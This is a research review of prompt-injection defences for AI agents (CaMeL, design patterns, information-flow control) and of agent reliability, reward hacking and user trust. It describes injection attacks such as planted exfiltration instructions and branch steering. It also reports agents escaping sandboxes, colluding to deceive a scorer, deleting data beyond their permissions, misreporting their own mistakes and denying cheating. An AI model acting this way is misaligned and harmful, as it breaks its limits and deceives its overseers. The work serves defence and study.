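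The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no security policies. They asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The coordinator handled this text as data, but then included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the extra email. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by having the interpreter refuse any message that mixes the two. On their own set of injected tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and not at all with the two channels.

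Nikolaou and colleagues added another check, which examines the finished program before any tool runs. Their software maps every route the program could take and tests the map against rules that cover the whole run, such as a rule that nobody disconnects a computer before someone has confirmed the alert. Because the map simplifies loops, the software sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

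CaMeL is one of several ways to apply the same idea. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The patterns limit what agents can do, because the researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

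| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through outside data |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Get a document into the wrong group |
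| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text and fills in variables | Falsify a variable |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

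Context minimisation is for cases where the user is the attacker. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount can affect which offers it looks up, but the system removes the customer's wording from the model's context before the chatbot presents those offers.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered an email and calendar assistant. They expected that planning first would rarely make it less useful, because the choice and order of its actions seldom depend on what an email says. They were less optimistic about the security of its replies. If the user answers an attacker's email, hidden text in that email might get the reading model to encode private information in the reply using invisible characters. Planning first would not prevent this, because the plan would be correct and the reply would go to the recipient the user chose. A model that reads only the attacker's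 email has no private information to leak, so the builders also have to restrict what each reading model receives.

The paper offers case studies rather than measurements. Later researchers have tried the patterns on harder tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that fixing the plan first is poorly suited to long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep inspecting results and changing course.

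Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another hard case, because a planning model that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made this work by having the planning model write a separate branch for each likely situation. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for office tasks with ordinary tools, and about half of the steps never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but it was open to an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and because the program already contains a step for closing cookie notices, the agent clicks through to the attacker's site while still following its plan.

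### What the protection costs

In most measurements, these designs complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% in earlier work on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent distributes among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss came from having to write the program without seeing any data, not from blocked actions, since no security policy was on. Stronger models are apparently better at writing programs this way, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve. The separate channels for instructions and data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than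 one point for the two strongest models.

Labels and policies can also sharply reduce the number of tasks a system completes. In *SPA* (2026), a system that plans first, switching on information-flow control cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL could probably do better than this, since rivals have little reason to tune a competitor's system. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing a program, rewriting it after errors and repeatedly calling the reading model.

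A benchmark of known attacks can't measure the main benefit of a guarantee, which is that it holds against attacks nobody has invented yet. On such a benchmark, these losses can look too large for the protection gained. SPA's developers gave up 24 points of usefulness to stop four attacks, since only four of 949 had succeeded before they switched on the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in their tests without CaMeL, but they used fixed attacks and warn that the perfect score may not hold against adaptive ones.

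Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also object to the usual benchmark comparison, in which the unprotected agent acts without asking anyone. Real products often ask first. In a popular code editor, for instance, GitHub Copilot reads files on its own but requests approval for other actions. A fairer question is how much an agent gets done before it has to interrupt someone. The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, all using OpenAI's o3-mini model.

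| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Adds labels and asks only when a policy check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also keeps untrusted data in variables | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also tells the model about the labels and policies | 59.1% | About 17 |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which comes from an earlier Microsoft project. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. The model may open a variable if it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy restricts what the model can do afterwards.

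By this measure, the protected agents are more useful because the labels show which actions are safe without a person's approval. That is a strong reason to use them if a company's agent would otherwise keep asking for approval, but it won't persuade a company that already lets its agent act alone and accepts the risk.

### Who writes the rules for an open-ended task

A reference monitor is only as good as its policy, and a policy is harder to write for an agent than for a phone app. The app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task comes from a sentence typed by a user, who, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, may know nothing about security.

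*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sensible rule can be both too strict and too lax. One of CaMeL's policies for the benchmark lets the agent send money only if the recipient comes from the user's own request. If a user says "pay the bill in this email", the policy blocks a legitimate payment because the account number comes from the bill. If the user says "pay Joe back for the flowers", the policy accepts the recipient but doesn't check the amount. The agent may look up the price on a web page, where an attacker can inflate it.

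For other tasks, no one can write a complete policy in advance. A programmer who asks an agent to find out why a service crashes can't say which files it will have to change, because that depends on what the error log contains. A fixed plan can fail even without an attacker. If it uses a web address that the billing service has since retired, the agent can only repeat the failed request. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so the drawbacks of fixing them in advance may be greater in open-ended work than that benchmark shows.

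One proposal is to let plans and policies change during the task and have a language model judge each change. The judge would see only a structured summary of the change, never the raw web page or email, so an attacker would have little room to influence it. Its designers concede that this gives up a complete guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects a learned judge as the final authority, because nobody can specify what the judge should allow and then prove that it follows the specification. The paper instead proposes software that would translate the user's request into formal rules and verify the translation, which it lists as an unsolved research problem. For now, firm guarantees are available mainly for products with few functions, such as an email assistant, while a general programming agent still needs the judgement of a person or a model.

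### Labels that spread until everything is restricted

Information-flow control tends to become more restrictive as a session goes on. A language model mixes everything in its prompt, so the safe assumption is that each output depends on every input. Once the assistant has read a newsletter, everything it writes afterward in that session is untrusted. If it then opens a contract that only the user may read, its later output can go only to the user. After an hour of ordinary work, the policy may block nearly every useful action.

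Keeping data in variables slows this down, because the planning model's context stays free of untrusted data. Prudentia also lets the user *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, so an eleventh job hidden in white text becomes trusted too.

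Another approach is to help the agent recover when a policy blocks an action. *APPA* (2026) does this by offering it permitted alternatives. When its developers removed these, the agent completed only 35.0% of a set of long office tasks. No attack succeeded with or without the alternatives, so blocking alone provided the security, but the agent needed the alternatives for much of its usefulness. Researchers are also looking for ways to measure which inputs influenced an output, so that an input's label would carry over only to the outputs it influenced. Nobody can measure this reliably for a language model yet.

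### Approval without reading

All of these designs eventually require a person to decide whether to allow an action. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which people who see too many security prompts start to approve them without thinking, but they didn't measure this themselves. Their experiments assume that the person always stops a harmful action, so their finding that no attack succeeded doesn't account for a person approving one by mistake, the error that worries critics most.

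Even a careful person may lack the information to decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that many computer commands mean nothing to a non-expert, that invisible characters don't show up in a draft, and that reviewing an email by voice is much harder than reading it on a screen. The best answer so far is to ask rarely and show the person something the attacker can't alter, such as a label showing that the recipient's address came from a stranger's email. Fewer prompts should help, but these studies provide no evidence on how much more carefully people read prompts when they see fewer.

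### Very capable agents

A capable enough agent might find a vulnerability in the trusted parts of the system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off escaped their isolated environments through a shared service and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't prove that containment is useless, because the protection was incomplete. The shared service could reach the internet on the agents' behalf, which bypassed the check on direct connections and gave them more access than they needed.

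The explanation fits the facts, but almost any breach can be explained afterwards as a failure to apply some principle. The reply is more useful as a guide to the next design. Every shared service that an agent can reach belongs inside the security boundary, and a large general-purpose service is hard to check. The paper also points to an advantage of explicit rules over training. If engineers remove a permission and the monitor works, everything the policy already forbade stays forbidden, whereas retraining a model to fix one failure doesn't ensure that it will still avoid others.

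### Leaving the language model out

If the remaining risk is too high, builders can follow David C's advice and do the job without a language model. A company that wants every invoice from its accountant in one folder can use a mail rule that checks the sender's address and moves the message. Hidden text in the invoice has no effect on the rule, because nothing reads it as an instruction.

The choice can apply to a single step. A payment system might let a language model draft a polite reminder to a customer, while ordinary code takes the amount and the account number from the company's own records. The action selector restricts the model nearly as much, letting it only translate the user's words into one of a few fixed commands. Both designs lose the flexibility that makes people want an agent, and requests that the developers didn't foresee fail. For a bank transfer or a medical order,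 that may be better than carrying out the wrong action.

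## Reliability and how it differs from security

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system works under ordinary variation and accidental faults, such as an oddly worded request or a mail server that times out. Security is how well the system withstands someone looking for a way to make it fail. An email assistant that no stranger ever fools can still be unreliable, for example by telling the plumber to come on the wrong day.

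### One bad input in a million

Suppose an assistant handles every email correctly except the one in a million that contains a certain phrase, which makes the assistant forward the whole inbox to the sender. A user who gets 50 emails a day, or about 18,000 a year, would wait about 55 years on average for a failure. An attacker who knows the phrase can email it to the user and make the assistant fail on the first attempt and every later one.

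The two results differ because they answer different questions about the same assistant. Its failure rate in ordinary use is

sum over all inputs *x* of *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is the chance that *x* turns up, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the assistant fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker chooses the input, so *P*(*x*) no longer matters. The attacker only needs one input with *F*(*x*) = 1 that they can find and send.

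Ordinary testing estimates the sum. If testers try 10,000 typical emails, they have a 99% chance of never seeing the phrase. A company with a million such users would see about 18,000 failures a year. It might therefore discover the phrase before an attacker does, but an attacker could learn it from the same failures. The example makes the attack easier than usual, because an attacker normally has to search for a bad input through repeated attempts.

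### When one helps the other

Some measures improve both reliability and security. A memory error in Android can crash a phone or let an attacker take it over, and Rust prevents most such errors. Least privilege, which limits a system to the permissions it needs, also helps with both. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. No attacker was involved, but if the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, neither a mistake nor an attack could have led it to do so.

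Other measures protect only against accidents. A company could run two copies of a model and act on their output only when they agree. This catches random errors if the copies err independently, but an email written to fool one copy will probably fool the other. Even without an attacker, the copies may not err independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

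Reliability can help an attacker, because an attack that works once on a very consistent assistant will keep working. Security measures can also make a system less reliable for its users. If a strict filter meant to stop thieves blocks a genuine email from a customer, the user loses that message.

Pan and colleagues draw the boundary between reliability and security differently. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (including adversarial ones), and evidence for the exact configuration in use. This is a sensible checklist for a company whose assistant reads strangers' email. But a single failure rate covering both accidents and attacks would be hard to interpret, because the share of hostile emails depends on how many people decide to attack, which can change overnight.

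### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University made the most detailed attempt to measure the reliability of agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured more than how often a system works, and deliberately left out attacks.

| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
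|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Compliance with rules, severity of violations |

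"Safety" has a narrow meaning here, limited to the damage an agent does while carrying out legitimate tasks.

Each robustness metric divides the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. If an assistant completes 80 of 100 requests, but only 60 after someone rewords them without changing their meaning, its robustness to rewording is 60/80 = 0.75.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

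If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Outcome consistency compares the variance with that maximum:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of this quantity over all tasks. (An earlier preprint of the Princeton paper contained a mistake in this calculation, which readers spotted.)

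Two agents can have the same accuracy of 80% but differ in consistency. The first always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two. The eight tasks each score (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1, and the two failures each score (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so the agent's consistency is 1. The second agent solves each of the ten tasks 80% of the time. Every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so the agent's consistency is 0.36.

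A company that uses the first agent can find the two tasks it fails and give them to a person. With the second agent, the company has to check every task, and the chance that the agent gets all ten right is only about 11%. A developer who reports the best of five attempts at each task would also make the second agent look nearly perfect, because it will almost certainly succeed at least once. It succeeds all five times only 33% of the time.

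The metric has two drawbacks. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy. Researchers also have to estimate *p* from a limited number of runs, and the Princeton team used five. With so few runs, chance makes an agent look more consistent than it is, and the second agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

### Calibration and the other measures of confidence

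An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. To measure this, researchers sort an agent's tasks into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups *b* of (*n_b*/*N*) · | success rate in *b* − average confidence in *b* |

Here *n_b* is the number of tasks in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose an assistant is 90% confident about 50 requests and gets 35 of them right, which is 70%. It is 60% confident about another 50 and gets 30 right, which is 60%. Its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.9. Despite this high score, a user who lets the assistant act alone whenever it is 90% confident will get three wrong actions in ten instead of the expected one.

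An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every request is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which requests to check. Discrimination measures how often a success gets a higher confidence than a failure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% scores 0.84. An equally accurate agent that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.98.

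Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished a task. The answer helps a person decide which results to check, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

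A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. If an agent commits a serious violation, such as destroying a customer's records, in one task out of 100, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scores 0.8 on each of the other dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.8 to about 0.85. The Princeton team therefore kept safety separate and treats it as a hard constraint, so better scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety.

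The safety score alone can still mislead. An agent that commits a minor violation in four of 100 tasks also gets 0.99, though most companies would much prefer it to the agent that destroys records. The researchers therefore also report compliance and severity separately.

Compliance is a measure of reliability that counts broken rules even when breaking them does no harm. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent skips an identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong. But an impostor who guessed a booking reference could use the same shortcut, so measuring compliance can also reveal a security problem.

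### What the Princeton tests found

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. The team ran each task five times, tried five rewordings, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

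Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Progress also differed between the metrics. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but carried them out in a different order. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. Serious violations were rare, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

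The weak overall trend may partly come from how the researchers built the score. Consistency gives equal weight to the outcome, the path and the resources used, so an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route, which many users wouldn't mind. Low *outcome* consistency is harder to dismiss, but even there the comparison between models is slightly uneven. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but models that reason before answering don't offer that setting. Those models may therefore look less consistent than they would under equal conditions, although they were still generally more reliable than the others. The study also used only one agent set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations.

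### Tests of real work

The newest models in the Princeton study predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. For those, the research group Epoch AI has tested how well models do the work of Epoch's staff. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of requirements for a human employee's work that the model's output met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

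Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's scores mainly measure capability, since they show how good the work was and not how much it varied between runs. A pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in October bears on predictability. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models instead of its own mistake. A person who relied on it to flag its mistakes would have missed this one.

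Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is checked, or oversteps a boundary, instead of doing the task properly. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Reward hacking bears on the safety dimension, particularly compliance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

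| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in the ranking mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

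This test doesn't include an attacker, and the ranking of agents changes when there is one. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer who chose an agent by its cheating rate alone could get one that is easier to attack.

A low rate in one setting also may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages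 on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. A company that runs many agents together therefore can't rely only on a rate measured on single agents.

Asking agents whether they cheated isn't a reliable check either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

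### Will more capable models become reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring reliability is necessary because current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers will keep designing harder ones. They accept that it would be unnecessary for a model that gets everything right, because such a model would also be consistent.

According to the consistency formula, an agent with accuracy *a* must have a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, which is the consistency of the agent that solves every task 80% of the time. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but 80% accuracy is compatible with both of the agents described earlier.

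Some recent evidence favours the objection. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its launch, found that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he still thought it fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The rate at which Anthropic's models cheated also fell, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

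Newer models behave better, but greater capability may not be the cause. The Princeton researchers suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, though they couldn't confirm this. Consistency improved little over the same period, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The evidence fits the view that some kinds of reliability come with capability and others need separate work.

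How much separate work on reliability a product needs depends on who, if anyone, checks its results. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but not to a company that wants it to issue refunds unattended.

The objection is even weaker for security. A model could score 100% on GAIA, τ-bench and all of Epoch's tasks and still forward the inbox when it reads a certain phrase, because none of those tests includes anyone searching for that phrase.

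## How trust responds to errors

Users of an email assistant decide how far to depend on it from the replies they read and the mistakes they notice, because they never see its failure rate. The fifth premise of the argument for early protection is that users who encounter failures withdraw their trust. In experiments they often do, but people also keep accepting wrong answers from unreliable systems.

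### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something if it failed. Trustworthiness is how fit the system is to be depended on, whatever people think of it. Reliance is the act of depending on it, such as letting an email assistant send a reply without reading it first. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. A user who distrusts the assistant may still let it answer 50 emails because they are busy, and a user who trusts it may still write their own because they enjoy it.

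Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. Misuse in this sense does not imply malice. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

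Trust can also match a system's quality by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a user trusts the email assistant because its replies are polite. If a bad update made it confuse dates, its replies would still be polite and the user would trust it just as much. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the assistant is excellent.

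### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err made them trust it and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

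In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, using five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants and a statistical model both predicted business students' percentile ranks among their classmates. Some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw only their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

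The model was the better choice in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on this task, and 90% to 97% larger on another task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model's and the human predictions, 83% had seen the model do better. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

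In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen no predictions, and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's predictions and their own. I think the lower opinion of the model was partly reasonable, because it missed by 23 percentiles on average, which is probably worse than most people expect of a statistical model. But participants' own predictions missed by 27, and their confidence in themselves hardly differed between the two groups (2.70 and 2.66). Pride can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger.

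Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The findings can be reconciled, because in Dietvorst's studies too, participants who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. People seem to start with high expectations of an algorithm and lose them when they watch it work. Dietvorst's later *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. An email assistant that only drafts replies already gives its user this kind of control.

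The reaction to generative AI looks milder. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The last column of the table is the reward multiplied by the success rate they had seen.

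| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average reward at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures lowered the bids by only 6 cents, while the average reward fell by 20 cents. Participants bid too little for the good tool and close to the right price for the bad one. Some of this caution makes sense, because a participant's own badly worded request could also fail. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, as earlier research on simpler aids had found. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that chance could explain.

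### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms. More reliable aids helped people more, but below about 70% reliability, people did worse with an aid than without one.

A simple model shows how an aid can do harm. Suppose a person working alone is right in a share *h* of cases and the aid in a share *r*. The person follows the aid in a share *q* of cases, without being able to tell when it is wrong. Together they are right in a share

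*q r* + (1 − *q*) *h*

If *h* is 80%, *r* is 60% and *q* is one half, the result is 70%, so the aid has lowered the person's accuracy by ten points. In this model, an aid does harm whenever it is less accurate than its user. The threshold would be 80% for this person and 55% for someone who is right 55% of the time, so the 70% threshold is an average over many tasks, not a constant. Monfort (2017) similarly warned in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* that the 70% figure comes from a wide variety of studies.

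The model leaves out the time it takes to consider bad advice. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorting shapes into two categories took longer to reach correct answers with an aid that was right only half the time than with no aid.

People may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below the threshold of about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect automation*. With better aids, people err by depending on them too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes research in which people depended more on aids as reliability rose, but by less than the improvement justified.

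Telling people how accurate an aid is may not stop them from underestimating it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone worked with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants who had been told 60% or the true figure underestimated the aid's accuracy, while those who had been told 90% gave more accurate estimates.

The 70% figure is a poor guide for a language model that writes or acts, because how reliable such a model must be depends heavily on whether anyone checks its results.

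### Confident errors and hedged ones

A wrong answer that an AI system gives with 90% confidence might damage trust more than the same answer given with 40% confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were correct.

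In one experiment, a control group saw an AI that was right 70% of the time and usually less confident when it was wrong. Another group saw ten similar questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with more than 70% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the group that had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly.

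When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, one error had no clear effect on bets, but three or more did. Recovery was slow and incomplete. More than 25 questions after five confident errors, participants had relearned when to believe the AI, judging its answers about as well as people who had seen no such errors (90% against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, though by less than bets on mathematics.

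The experiment doesn't fully isolate confidence, because five wrong answers in a row are also more errors than the control group saw, which would have seen one or two in the same stretch. The bets measure trust only indirectly, because a participant who was sure the AI was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. The game took under seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether a loss of trust lasts into the following week.

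Unnecessary doubt also reduced earnings. Another group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence, and afterwards earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Hedging everything is therefore not a solution. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that accurate hedging could help people reject errors. When the researchers, who knew the answers, hedged every incorrect statement and no correct ones, people accepted 34% of the incorrect statements instead of 59%. Acceptance of correct statements hardly changed.

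The AI was less accurate when it placed the hedges itself. Using a measure of its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points for the wrong statements it had hedged and 18 points for correct statements overall, though neither change was statistically significant. If anything, people became more suspicious of all the statements. Stating uncertainty helps users only to the extent that the system can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

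Earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a confident tone can raise people's trust even in wrong answers. A company that tunes its assistant to sound confident may gain trust when users miss the assistant's mistakes, but lose more trust when they notice them.

### Apologies, explanations and corrections

Most research on repairing trust involves robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants' trust in a robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered some material successfully, and fell to 57.0 after it failed. An apology with a sad face raised trust to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On a second task, the apology recovered 38%.

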